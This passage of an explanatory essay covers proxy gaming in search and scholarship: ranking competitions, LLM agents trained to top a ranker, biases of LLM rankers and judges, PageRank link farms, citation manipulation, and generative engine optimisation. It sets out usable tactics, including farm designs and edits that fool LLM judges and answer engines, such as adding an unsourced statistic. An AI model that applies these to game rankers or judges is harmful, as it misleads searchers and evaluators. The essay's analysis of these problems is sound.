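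Bing's researchers made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judges experiments. They recommend reducing queries per session only when users still complete their tasks, because a low number can mean that people gave up.

This case is closest to causal Goodhart, and nobody was gaming anything. People who like a search engine probably use it more, but bad results also cause extra queries, which that correlation doesn't account for.

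### Ranking competitions

Publishers react to rankings too, and it is hard to study their reactions on the open web, where pages and rankers change for many reasons at once. Researchers in *competitive search*, the study of search when authors want to rank highly, therefore run small competitions:

1. The organisers choose a query and give each publisher a starting document.
2. The publishers edit their documents, usually to at most 150 words.
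3. A ranker whose workings are secret puts the documents in order.
4. The publishers see the order and each other's documents, but no scores, and edit again.

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these competitions, which was held with students. The students gradually made their documents more like those that had ranked first in earlier rounds.

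Raifer and colleagues also showed that moving towards the winning document is a sensible strategy for a publisher who knows only the ranking. Suppose documents lie on a line from 0 to 1, for example by how often they use the query's words, and publishers believe that the score rises to a single peak and then falls. A publisher at 0.2 loses to one at 0.6. The peak can't be below 0.2, because the score would then fall all the way from 0.2 to 0.6 and she would have won, so only a move towards the winner can help her. If editing also takes a little effort, her best strategy is to move to the nearest point that could still be the peak.

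The same thing seems to happen outside the classroom. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found that web documents that rose to first place for a query had become more similar to documents that had previously ranked highly for it.

Copying the top-ranked page can do more harm when that page is not the most useful one. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Goren and colleagues in which the organisers planted documents at the top of the ranking. Some were irrelevant to the query and others covered only one aspect of it. The students copied them, and their own documents became irrelevant or one-sided in the same way. An error in the ranker can therefore spread to the documents, leaving even a perfect ranker with fewer good ones to choose from.

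Mordo, Reinman and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing the score. After the ranker has chosen the first document, it scores each remaining document as

(1 − λ) × relevance − λ × similarity to the closest document already chosen

where λ sets the weight on variety. Take a λ of 0.5. A near-copy of the winner with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 scores −0.025, while a different page with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.2. In theory, some publishers should then stop competing for first place and try to come second with something different. In their competitions, publishers did copy less and the documents stayed more varied than under a ranker that used relevance alone.

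### When language models write the documents

Competitions between document agents are much cheaper to run than competitions between people. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator for agent competitions and compared its results with those of a student competition that used the same E5 ranker. In each simulated game, four copies of the small language model Llama 3.1, with different personas such as an English teacher or a professional editor, competed for 30 rounds, while the student competition had lasted seven.

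The agents also copied winners, and their documents were more alike than the students' were. The difference in outright copying was small in some games. After seven rounds, four students had on average 3.8 different documents, and four agents had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. The difference was larger in other games. When five copies of another model, Gemma, competed, only about half of the documents were still distinct by the end. Some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design, since all the agents in a game ran on the same model. Publishers who use different models might copy each other less.

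The documents became less varied without an obvious loss of quality. Three crowd workers judged each top-ranked document, and its grade was the number who approved. The agents' documents got between 2.3 and 2.7 for quality, compared with about 2.1 for the students', and slightly lower grades for relevance. Relevance showed no clear trend over the rounds. When the prompt told agents not to copy, their documents were more varied but mostly somewhat worse, perhaps because the winners they would otherwise have copied were good.

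These games also provide evidence on whether AI tools level out differences in gaming skill. The most successful student in each game won 2.62 times an equal share of the rounds on average, and the most successful agent won 1.4 times an equal share. If every round were decided by chance, the luckiest of four players would still win about 1.8 times an equal share over seven rounds, and about 1.4 times over 30. So some students were better at the game than others, but when every player used the same AI tool, wins were spread about as evenly as chance would spread them.

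Optimising for rank can improve relevance. When Bardas and colleagues' prompted agents competed directly against students, human judges found 80 percent of the agents' documents relevant, compared with about 65 percent of the students'. The results for quality were mixed. One agent's documents were acceptable more often than its student opponents' (91 percent against 73 percent), but the other agent's were acceptable less often (82 percent against 93 percent).

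### Training an agent on rankings

All of those agents relied on prompts. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to write text that ranks highly, using reinforcement learning from ranker feedback (*RLRF*). This resembles the common practice of training chatbots on people's preferences, except that the preferences come from a ranker.

Each training example consists of a prompt, the document that the ranker put first and the document that it put last. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues generated the documents in two ways. In the *static* version, a model wrote a document for a query and then five revisions of it, which the ranker put in order. In the *dynamic* version, five copies of the model competed against each other, and the example came from an early round. The researchers used 450 queries for training, with one example per query, and another 50 for testing.

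They trained the models with a variant of *direct preference optimisation*, which changes a model so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred document and less likely to write the rejected one. For each example, the basic method minimises

−log σ(β [log(p(top)/p₀(top)) − log(p(bottom)/p₀(bottom))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a document, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison counts. Training requires only which document ranked first and which ranked last, without access to the ranker's scores or code.

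In the tests, one trained agent played 30 rounds against four untrained agents that had only prompts and were either copies of the same model or based on different models. The E5 ranker decided the winner of each round. With five agents, an average agent would win 20 percent of the rounds. The table gives the results for agents whose prompts contained the full rankings of the last two rounds, with the best untrained opponent's win rate in brackets.

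| Model | Training data | Wins against other models | Wins against its own untrained copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Static | 29% (20%) | 58% (17%) |
| Mistral | Dynamic | 60% (11%) | 75% (10%) |
| Gemma | Dynamic | 34% (19%) | 54% (15%) |
| Llama | Dynamic | 24% (24%) | 59% (14%) |
| Qwen | Dynamic | 33% (18%) | 49% (16%) |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training, and training on 450 examples made it the strongest. The dynamic data helped it far more than the static data, which suggests that it learned about its opponents as well as the ranker. Only Llama failed to beat its best opponent from another model. So the even spread of wins among identical agents disappears once one publisher trains its agent and the others don't.

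The advantage partly carried over to rankers that the agent had not trained on. The Mistral agent trained on E5 won 27 percent of rounds under a different version of E5, 29 percent under BM25 and 28 percent under Contriever, where it did not do significantly better than its best opponent. An agent trained on Contriever did much better, winning 44 and 50 percent under the two versions of E5 and 58 percent under BM25. Keeping the ranker secret or changing it occasionally therefore offers some protection, but how much depends on which ranker the publisher trained the agent on.

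These win rates measure success on the proxy. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues also had crowd workers judge the relevance of documents written by the trained Mistral agents and by one untrained opponent in each game. Each document's grade was again the number of workers, out of three, who called it relevant. In the first round, the trained agents averaged 2.73 and the untrained ones 1.83, so training had improved performance on the goal as well as the proxy, at least for topical relevance.

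By round 30 that had changed. The next table shows the last round for the agent trained on dynamic data.

| Opponents | Trained agent's relevance | Untrained agent's relevance | Trained agent's wins | Untrained agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | 2.80 | 2.77 | 66% | 6% |
| Its own untrained copies | 2.23 | 2.30 | 72% | 14% |

The judges saw no significant difference in relevance between the two agents' documents, but the ranker still put the trained agent first in about two thirds of the games or more. Searchers could mostly no longer use first place to tell which of these documents was more relevant. This looks like the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy stops being informative while performance on the goal stays high.

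It could still be worse than that, because nobody judged whether the documents were true, well written or useful. In a separate one-round test, an automatic check measured how many sentences followed from the original document. The trained agent's score of 0.41 gives some reason for concern, since students scored 0.79, although the untrained agent scored only 0.35. A low score doesn't prove that the agent made things up, because a new sentence may be accurate. Some of the trained agent's wins may also have reflected real improvements that the judges had no way to record, since a yes-or-no question about relevance can't distinguish a good page from an excellent one. The experiment shows that a publisher can train an agent to reach the top of a ranking, but not whether searchers gain or lose as a result.

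### Language models as rankers and judges

Another weakness of language-model rankers is that they seem to prefer machine-written text. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite two 2024 papers by Sunhao Dai and co-authors for this finding, and their own experiments show that the match between writer and ranker strongly affects how far a document rises. They had different agents edit documents from student competitions, then measured how many places each document rose as a share of the most it could have risen. For example, a document that goes from fourth to second out of five rises two of a possible three places and scores 0.67.

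| Editor | BM25 | E5 | Gemma as ranker | Llama as ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Word-matching agent | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| E5 agent | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma agent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Llama agent | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Under each ranker, the agent built on the same method or model earned the largest rewards. The figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance, because each is for the settings that worked best against that ranker. But this strengthens the evidence for the pattern, since the mismatched agents were also tuned for the ranker they faced and still did worse. If the Llama agent's edits had simply made the pages better, they should have earned about as much under Gemma as under Llama.

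Nachimovsky and colleagues also found that rankers were worse at putting the most relevant document first when the collection mixed human and machine writing. For human-written queries, the language-model rankers' average score for the top result was 92.8 out of 100 on human documents, 91.3 on machine-written ones and 89.8 on the mixed collection. Bias towards one kind of author could explain only part of this, because the word-overlap rankers showed a similar drop. The mixed lists also contained more documents, which makes it harder to pick the best one.

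The same preferences matter when a language model replaces the human judges who evaluate a ranker. Human judgements are slow and expensive. In *CSP*, for example, the budget covered judgements of only the top document from every second round. A model that judges relevance does almost the same job as a model that ranks, because it assesses whether a document matches a query. Anything that misleads the ranker, such as confident wording, a restatement of the query or prose in the model's own style, is therefore likely to mislead the judge too.

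When a team uses the same judge to tune and evaluate a search engine, the judge's bias can make a worse engine look better. Suppose the judge's grade equals a page's usefulness plus 0.5 if a machine wrote it. With version A of the engine, the top results have an average usefulness of 2.0 and machines wrote 20 percent of them, so the average grade is 2.1. With version B, the average usefulness is 1.8 and machines wrote 80 percent, so the average grade is 2.2. The team picks B and reports progress, although its users are worse off. Testing on new queries won't reveal the mistake because the judge's grades have the same bias there.

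A judge built on a different model would help, but perhaps only partly. In the table above, the Gemma ranker rewarded the Llama agent's edits less than the Llama ranker did, but still three times as much as it rewarded the students' edits. Some of that gap may reflect real improvement and some a bias the two models share, and their scores can't separate the two.

Authors who know about such preferences have a reason to exploit them. Nachimovsky and colleagues use their own paper as an example, since researchers who suspect that reviewers rely on language models have an incentive to write for the models. They also point out that a fixed set of test documents can't show how publishers will respond to a new ranker, and they recommend simulations with document agents instead. The resulting documents still have to be judged, however, and if a language model judges them, the evaluation becomes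 circular again.

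## Links and citation counts as measures of quality

A ranker can count how many other people refer to a page instead of judging its text. A publisher can rewrite her own page in minutes, but she can't easily make strangers link to it. Brin and Page treat links as citations for this reason in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (2012), a reprint of the 1998 paper that introduced Google. They argue that Yahoo's homepage would probably not link to a page that was poor or broken.

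Researchers had counted citations long before that. A citation is a by-product of other work. A researcher who cites a paper has normally spent time reading it, and risks embarrassment if it turns out to be wrong.

Even so, many citations don't endorse the cited work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, examined about 64,000 passages in 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences held in 2025. Only 21 percent of the human authors' citations supported the cited work, while 19 percent disputed it or treated it as a competitor and 60 percent merely mentioned it. A language model assigned these labels, which agreed moderately well with those of three human annotators. The papers that authors merely mentioned had about 670 citations, compared with 322 for those they argued against, so very famous papers probably collect many citations that are weak evidence of their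 quality. Authors also often cite people close to them in the co-author network, especially when they want support for a claim.

A citation count includes every citation, whatever the reason for it. A link count has the same problem, since a blogger who links to a scam to warn her readers raises the scam's score.

### PageRank and link farms

Brin and Page's score, *PageRank*, gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have high scores. The PageRank of page A is

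PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is a damping factor, usually 0.85. With that value, each page divides 85 percent of its score equally among the pages it links to. Brin and Page compare this to a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. As printed, the formula gives an average score of 1 if every page contains at least one link, although Brin and Page write that all scores add up to one. For that to be true, the term 1 − d would have to be divided by the number of pages.

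A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Suppose someone creates 100 such pages and links each only to one target page, an arrangement known as a *link farm*. Each farm page passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the target's score rises from 0.15 to 0.15 + 12.75 = 12.9. That is almost 13 times the average, although nobody else has linked to the target.

The owner can raise the target's score further by linking the target back to the farm pages. If the target's score is x, each farm page then scores 0.15 + 0.85x/100. The target's score is therefore x = 0.15 + 85 × (0.15 + 0.0085x), which gives x ≈ 46.5.

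| Design of a farm with 100 pages | Target's score |
|---|---|
| Each page links only to the target | 12.9 |
| The target also links back to every page | 46.5 |
| Each page links to the target and four unrelated pages | 2.7 |

The farm works because the formula gives every page a starting score of 0.15, even if no other page links to it. Brin and Page suggested giving that score only to one page or a chosen group, which they said could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". The farm pages would then score 0 and pass nothing on. A later method, TrustRank, starts from pages that people have checked. *PageRank optimization applied to spam detection* (2012) measures how far TrustRank and another method, MaxRank, demote spam pages.

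Boldi, Santini and Vigna mention in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor* that changing the damping factor, d, can also help to expose farms. The target of the simplest farm would score 25.5 with d at 0.5 and 4.8 with d at 0.95, while the average page would stay at 1.

Search engines also acted on individual links and sites. In 2005 they introduced a "nofollow" tag to mark links that a site doesn't vouch for, such as those in readers' comments, and Google's Penguin update of 2012 demoted sites whose incoming links looked manufactured. People who run link farms can disguise them, and *An Analysis of Optimal Link Bombs* (2011) describes research on doing this while losing as little PageRank as possible. The last row of the table shows how much PageRank is lost with a simple disguise. The owner would need 500 pages instead of 100 to get back to 12.9.

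Link sellers also moved to real websites, where they pay for links inside ordinary-looking articles. A page with a score of 30 and 20 links passes on 1.275 through each link, as much as ten undisguised farm pages. AI writing tools make the 500 disguised pages very cheap, but they lower the price of a link from an established site much less.

Links can also become a less reliable measure of quality when nobody is selling them. A writer who needs a source may search for one and link to the first result. That link reflects the ranking more than the writer's own judgement, but the ranker will count it as new evidence that the page deserves first place.

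### Citation metrics and how people inflate them

Universities and funders use three main measures. An author's *citation count* is the number of times other works cite hers. Her *h-index* is the largest number h such that h of her papers have at least h citations each. For example, an author whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has a citation count of 28 and an h-index of 4. A journal's *impact factor* for 2025 is the number of citations made that year to what it published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of research articles and reviews it published in those two years.

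Measures based on citations are easy to raise by planting a few. If a journal published 200 articles and received 600 citations, its impact factor is 3, and 100 planted citations raise it to 3.5. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports that paper mills, companies that write and sell research papers, have offered editors such citations as a bribe. The mill pays the editor for publishing its papers and promises to cite the editor's journal in others. The article reports at least 12 cases in which mills bribed editors.

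Self-citation is harder to judge, because most researchers build on their own earlier work. Citation cartels, whose members agree to cite one another, can also look like ordinary collaboration. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers. Three paper mills produced over 90 percent of them, and the mills' papers cited one another in more than 40 percent of cases. A study of more than 20,000 authors in the PubMed database estimated that up to about 16 percent may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. The estimate is based on unusual citation patterns, so it can't establish what any of those authors intended.

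Experiments with fake papers give clearer evidence. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012), in *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, put six documents by an invented author on a university website. Google Scholar, Google's free index of academic work, included them, which added six citations to each of 129 real papers, or 774 in total.

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics at ten leading universities for *Google Scholar is manipulatable*. Most respondents who evaluated candidates for jobs or promotion considered citations, and over 60 percent of those who did got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so the figures may not be representative.

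Ibrahim and colleagues then invented a researcher at an invented university, had ChatGPT write 20 articles under his name, and uploaded them to three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review. The articles cited only his own work. Google Scholar gave him 380 citations and an h-index of 19, exactly what 20 papers would produce if each cited the other 19. It also indexed some papers that existed only as entries in his bibliographies. He became the site's 36th most cited researcher in the field of "Fake News". One server later deleted his articles, but the citations stayed on Google Scholar.

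They also bought him 50 citations from a company for $300. The citations appeared within 40 days in five papers, four of them in the same journal.

To find customers of citation-selling services, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the *c²-index*, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a person at least n times. They multiplied it by the share of the person's citations that comes from those papers, to avoid flagging people who are simply famous. No Nobel laureate in their data scored above 2 on this adjusted index, while 485 scientists scored 5 or more. One author had received exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers, all in one year. If databases published the index, sellers could keep a customer's score low by spreading the same 2,025 citations over more papers, which is easy when a language model writes the papers.

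Richardson (2025) wrote in May, in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, that the site still appeared to have done nothing about citation manipulation almost a year after a cat named Larry became its most highly cited cat.

### Machine-written papers that carry citations

Citation sellers now seem to work on a larger scale. For *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. Many of the recent papers looked machine-written and had co-authors who didn't seem to exist. The researchers found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author had received 22 of 27 citations from these groups, and another 224 of 436.

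Erdoğan and colleagues could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some of the lists may not have been fully identical. A similar search of almost 35,000 physics papers found 309 groups, but most were very small. The accounts seem intended to game citation counts, although being cited in such a group doesn't prove that an author paid for the citation.

Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* shows how hard it can be to identify who planted citations. A data scientist found a reworded copy of her own preprint, with six invented authors and many irrelevant references. The researcher whom the copy cited most had a paper with 91 citations, all but four from preprint servers. He denied any involvement and said he had reported the fakes himself. The people who investigated acknowledged that someone could use this method to discredit a colleague.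 The citation count is equally misleading in either case, but only the person who planted the citations can know whether they were meant to promote the researcher or discredit him.

AI may also have changed what paper mills sell. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the publishers' association ALPSP, suggests that authors who can generate a paper themselves no longer need to buy one. Mills increasingly offer packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations instead.

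### Invented references

Language models also make up references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large scholarly databases. Because some real references also fail to match, the researchers counted only failures above the rate from before language models were widespread. Projecting from data up to August, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections. The estimated rate in August was between 0.21 and 0.39 percent in three of the collections and 1.91 percent in SSRN, which hosts social-science preprints.

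An audit in *The Lancet* found the same trend in biomedical papers. The share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Much of this is probably drift, since Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contained only a few invented references, as one would expect if authors accepted a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. But *Practical Neurology* notes that the *Lancet* audit couldn't distinguish careless use of AI from paper mills or deliberate misconduct.

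An invented reference can give a real person credit. Zhao and colleagues matched some of the authors named in invented references to real people, who had 58.3 percent more citations than researchers credited in comparable real references. Google Scholar's treatment of the fictional researcher suggests that at least some of the invented references could count towards real profiles.

Moderators and editors miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent get past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint server. In a set of biology preprints that journals later published, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published version. Automatic checkers help, but they raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references. The most sensitive caught 32 of 33 bad references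 but also flagged 36 of 71 good ones.

### Which papers language models recommend

Real references that a model chooses badly could affect citation counts more than invented ones because they are much more common. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from conference papers and asked six models to write replacements that cited real papers. For the same type of citation, the models chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. Between 11 and 17 percent of the models' citations disputed or competed with the cited work, compared with 19 percent of the human authors' citations, and the models replaced critical citations with supportive ones much more often than the reverse.

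A preference for highly cited papers can widen the gap in citations between papers of equal quality. Suppose two equally good papers have 100 and 50 citations, and models add another 100 in proportion to those counts. The papers end up with about 167 and 83, so the gap grows from 50 to about 83 even though nobody has compared the papers. This is drift, because nobody is trying to promote the first paper.

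A model might prefer highly cited papers because they are better. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping each paper's title and abstract and swapping the information about its prestige. Eight models each recommended one of ten papers per query. The swap changed 2,328 of 5,940 recommendations, or 39 percent, and the changes tended to favour the paper with the more prestigious details. Some of the changes may have been due to chance, since a model can answer the same query differently each time. In a pilot with three small models, the prestige of the journal or conference mattered most, followed by the authors' h-indices. Citation counts mattered less, and the authors' institutions hardly mattered.

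Telling a model to ignore prestige didn't reliably solve the problem. Its explanations mentioned prestige much less, but its choices didn't change as much. A mild instruction to ignore prestige even made the three most advanced models' recommendations more sensitive to the swap.

Hiding prestige information from AI models doesn't make them spread citations evenly. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models real titles and abstracts with false author names and no citation counts. Each time, a model saw 30 papers drawn at random from a set of 120 and could cite at most ten. The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of the citations, compared with 15.6 percent under random choice.

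The models came from three companies but largely favoured the same papers. Even the best mixture of models kept 55 percent of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference on 53 of the same tasks, but one expert did 41 of them, so the comparison is weaker than the number of experts suggests. It is also unclear whether the models favour these papers because they learned from the existing citation record or because they favour a certain kind of abstract.

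However, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors who adopt language models cite more books, as well as younger and less-cited work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, which recorded what models chose on their own. An author can use AI search to find unfamiliar papers and then choose among them herself. Zhao and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because papers with invented references, whose authors had presumably checked least, also cited more prominent researchers in their genuine references. The results a search tool shows may also matter. In the simulations of *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025), replacing the usual search results with random papers reduced concentration more than hiding citation counts did.

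### Agreement with expert judgement

Citation counts still partly agree with expert judgement. In comparisons with Britain's national research assessments, in which panels of academics grade submitted work, agreement is usually modest for single papers and weak in much of the humanities. It is much stronger for whole departments in fields such as physics and clinical medicine.

Averaging can explain why citations correlate more strongly with quality for departments than for single papers. Suppose the quality of papers has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from differences between departments, and citations add independent noise with a variance of 5. For single papers, the correlation between citations and quality is √(1/6), or 0.41. When 100 papers from each department are averaged, the variance of quality is 0.208 and the variance of the noise is 0.05, so the correlation rises to 0.90.

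Averaging removes only errors that differ from paper to paper. If a department encourages its staff to trade citations, all of its papers' citation counts rise. The next table includes a shared error of this kind with a variance of 0.2.

| Errors in the citation counts | Correlation for single papers | Correlation for department averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Independent noise and shared gaming | 0.40 | 0.67 |

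The gaming is hard to notice in single papers, but it makes comparisons between departments much less reliable. A preference shared by language models could have a similar effect if it favours whole topics or writing styles.

Hiring committees mostly compare individuals, who have far fewer papers to average over and whose citation counts are much cheaper to inflate. The $300 package of 50 citations adds 2.5 percent to the count of a department whose 100 papers have 2,000 citations, but it doubles the count of a young researcher who has 50.

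## Being cited and recommended by AI answer engines

An *answer engine*, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, searches the web, writes an answer and links some of its sentences to pages it found. A language model chooses which pages to cite. Publishers want these citations because the links may bring readers. Readers may take a citation as a sign that the page supports the sentence and is trustworthy, so the citation serves as a proxy for both. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means editing content so that answer engines cite it, use it or recommend what it describes.

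### From question to click

Suppose someone asks an answer engine how to get red wine out of a wool carpet.

1. The engine either searches the web or answers from what its model has already learned.
2. If it searches, it turns the question into one or more queries and retrieves candidate pages.
3. A reranker puts the candidates in order, and the top few go to the language model.
4. The model writes an answer and cites some of those pages.
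5. The person reads the answer and may click a citation.

A page can lose its chance of being cited at any step in producing an answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test with Swiss queries in which ChatGPT didn't search the web in 57.8 percent of runs.

When ChatGPT searches, it rewords the user's question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions to ChatGPT 5.5 Instant 20 times each and recorded the searches behind the answers. The model never searched for a question exactly as the user typed it. In about 70 percent of the runs with Chinese questions, it searched only in English. On average, it retrieved about 23 main candidates per answer and cited six or seven pages, counting supporting pages attached to a citation. A slower "Thinking" setting of version 5.4 sent almost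 12 queries per answer, often in several rounds.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of almost 69,000 Google searches, which found that only 1 percent of people who saw an AI summary clicked one of its sources. When there was no summary, 15 percent clicked an ordinary result.

Leaving the click aside, Martinez writes the probability of being cited as a product:

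P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the engine always searches, and a page about wool carpets has a 0.30 chance of being retrieved and, once retrieved, a 0.20 chance of being cited. Its overall chance of being cited is 0.060. The owner asks a chatbot to make the page sound more expert, and the chance of citation after retrieval rises to 0.23. But the new version uses "tannin discolouration" instead of "wine stain", so it matches fewer searches. Its chance of retrieval falls to 0.24, and its overall chance of being cited falls to 0.24 × 0.23, or 0.055. An experiment that began with retrieved pages would show a 15 percent gain, although the page has lost 8 percent of its citations. The page would have broken even with a retrieval chance of about 0.26.

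### Where "up to 40 percent" comes from

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), the study that named generative engine optimisation, gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results for each query and had it write an answer with citations. The researchers then had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random, and generated the answer again. They tried nine kinds of edit.

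The main measure was each page's share of the answer. It counts the words in the sentences that cite a page and gives more weight to sentences near the start. The shares of the five pages add up to 100.

| Edit | Average share of the edited page |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7 |
| Unusual words | 20.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 |
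| References to sources | 24.6 |
| Smoother prose | 24.7 |
| Statistics | 25.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 |

The increase from 19.3 to 27.2 is a gain of 41 percent, and is the main source of the claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40 percent". The result held up to some extent on Perplexity, a commercial engine, where added quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. However, Martinez points out that this test used only 200 examples and uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

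The page's share of the answer rose by 41 percent, but the study involved no clicks, so it can't show whether readership would rise as much. A page that an engine never retrieves also has no share to increase. Even under generous assumptions, the gain in visitors is small in absolute terms. If 10,000 people get answers written from these five pages, 1 percent of them click a citation, and the clicks are divided in proportion to the shares, the page's visitors rise from 19 to 27.

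Real traffic data are scarce and hard to interpret. Martinez describes a study of one website whose owners had optimised some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unoptimised pages also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because ChatGPT was growing. After allowing for that growth, the study estimated that optimisation had increased visits 1.82-fold, but a placebo test left real doubt about whether optimisation was the cause.

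Some of the edits in Aggarwal and colleagues' examples look like gaming. One edit added an unsourced claim of a "staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade to a page about whether robots should replace human workers, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent. The paper presents this and two other examples as cases in which visibility rose without any substantial new information, so the proxy improved while readers learned little or were possibly misled.

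Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once. When every page added references, the share of the answer that came from the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115.1 percent, and the top-ranked page's share fell by 30.3 percent. They see this as a way for small creators to compete with large companies, since an answer engine reads the text and small sites find it hard to collect links. The change would be good for readers if Google had ranked the fifth page too low, but if Google's order was roughly right, the edits moved attention from better pages to worse ones. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it measured each page's share of the answer and not whether the answers got better.

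### Adding competitors and retrieval

Later benchmarks relaxed both assumptions that made the first results look strong. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar edits on more than 1,900 queries in six domains, three involving product recommendations and three involving question answering. It measured whether each edit made the answer cite the page earlier.

With GPT-4o mini writing the answers, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain showed a statistically significant gain. All three were in product recommendation, and there were none with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best edit, which put a short summary at the top of a product description, moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places. Putting the unedited description first in the material that the model read moved the product up by 2.77 places. This suggests that traditional search ranking still matters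 a great deal, because it can determine the order in which the model reads the descriptions.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the first study mainly to the choice of measure, since a page can take up more of an answer without being cited earlier. I find this only partly convincing, because the first study's position-weighted shares rose almost as much as its raw word counts. The newer models and different domains may also matter.

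They then let more sellers use the same edit. Early adopters gained the most, and the average gain fell towards zero as adoption approached 100 percent, because a product can move up the order of citations only if another moves down.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) restored the retrieval step in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a search engine over 171,003 web pages, with a BM25 retriever, a neural reranker and GPT-5 mini to write the answers. For each of 2,700 queries, they picked a page that had reached GPT-5 mini, edited it without using the query, put it back in the collection and ran the whole search again. The table averages the results of ten editing methods.

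| Part of the page edited | In the top 20 at retrieval | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Body text | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Title, description and other structural fields | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Editing the body text, as most GEO methods do, made a page less likely to be cited, partly because some edits replaced words people search for with words they don't, such as "sleeping" with "somnolence". AutoGEO, a rewriter that learns rules from what engines prefer, did worst when applied to the body text, cutting citations from 0.50 to 0.39. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) had evaluated AutoGEO on both visibility and the usefulness of the engine's answers, but with the candidate pages already chosen.

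The results probably overstate the harm somewhat. Kim and colleagues selected only pages that had ranked in the top ten, so any edit, even a neutral one, could only lower that figure. The retrieval loss also depends on the retriever, and with one that compares meanings through embeddings, the average fell only from 0.68 to 0.66. Tailoring each edit to a stage of the search, by putting key names and numbers in the title fields and the main claim at the start of the text, raised citations to 0.58. So GEO can work, but a publisher who follows general writing tips may easily end up worse off.

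*Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that the standard way to compare methods is still to hold the candidate pages fixed. Benchmarks also differ in the edits they allow. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanity's Last Choice* that a method that may rewrite a whole page has more freedom than one that may only append a short text, so a higher score doesn't prove that the first method is better. They recommend measuring a page's visibility separately from how well the engine carries out the user's request.

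### Whether cited pages support the answer

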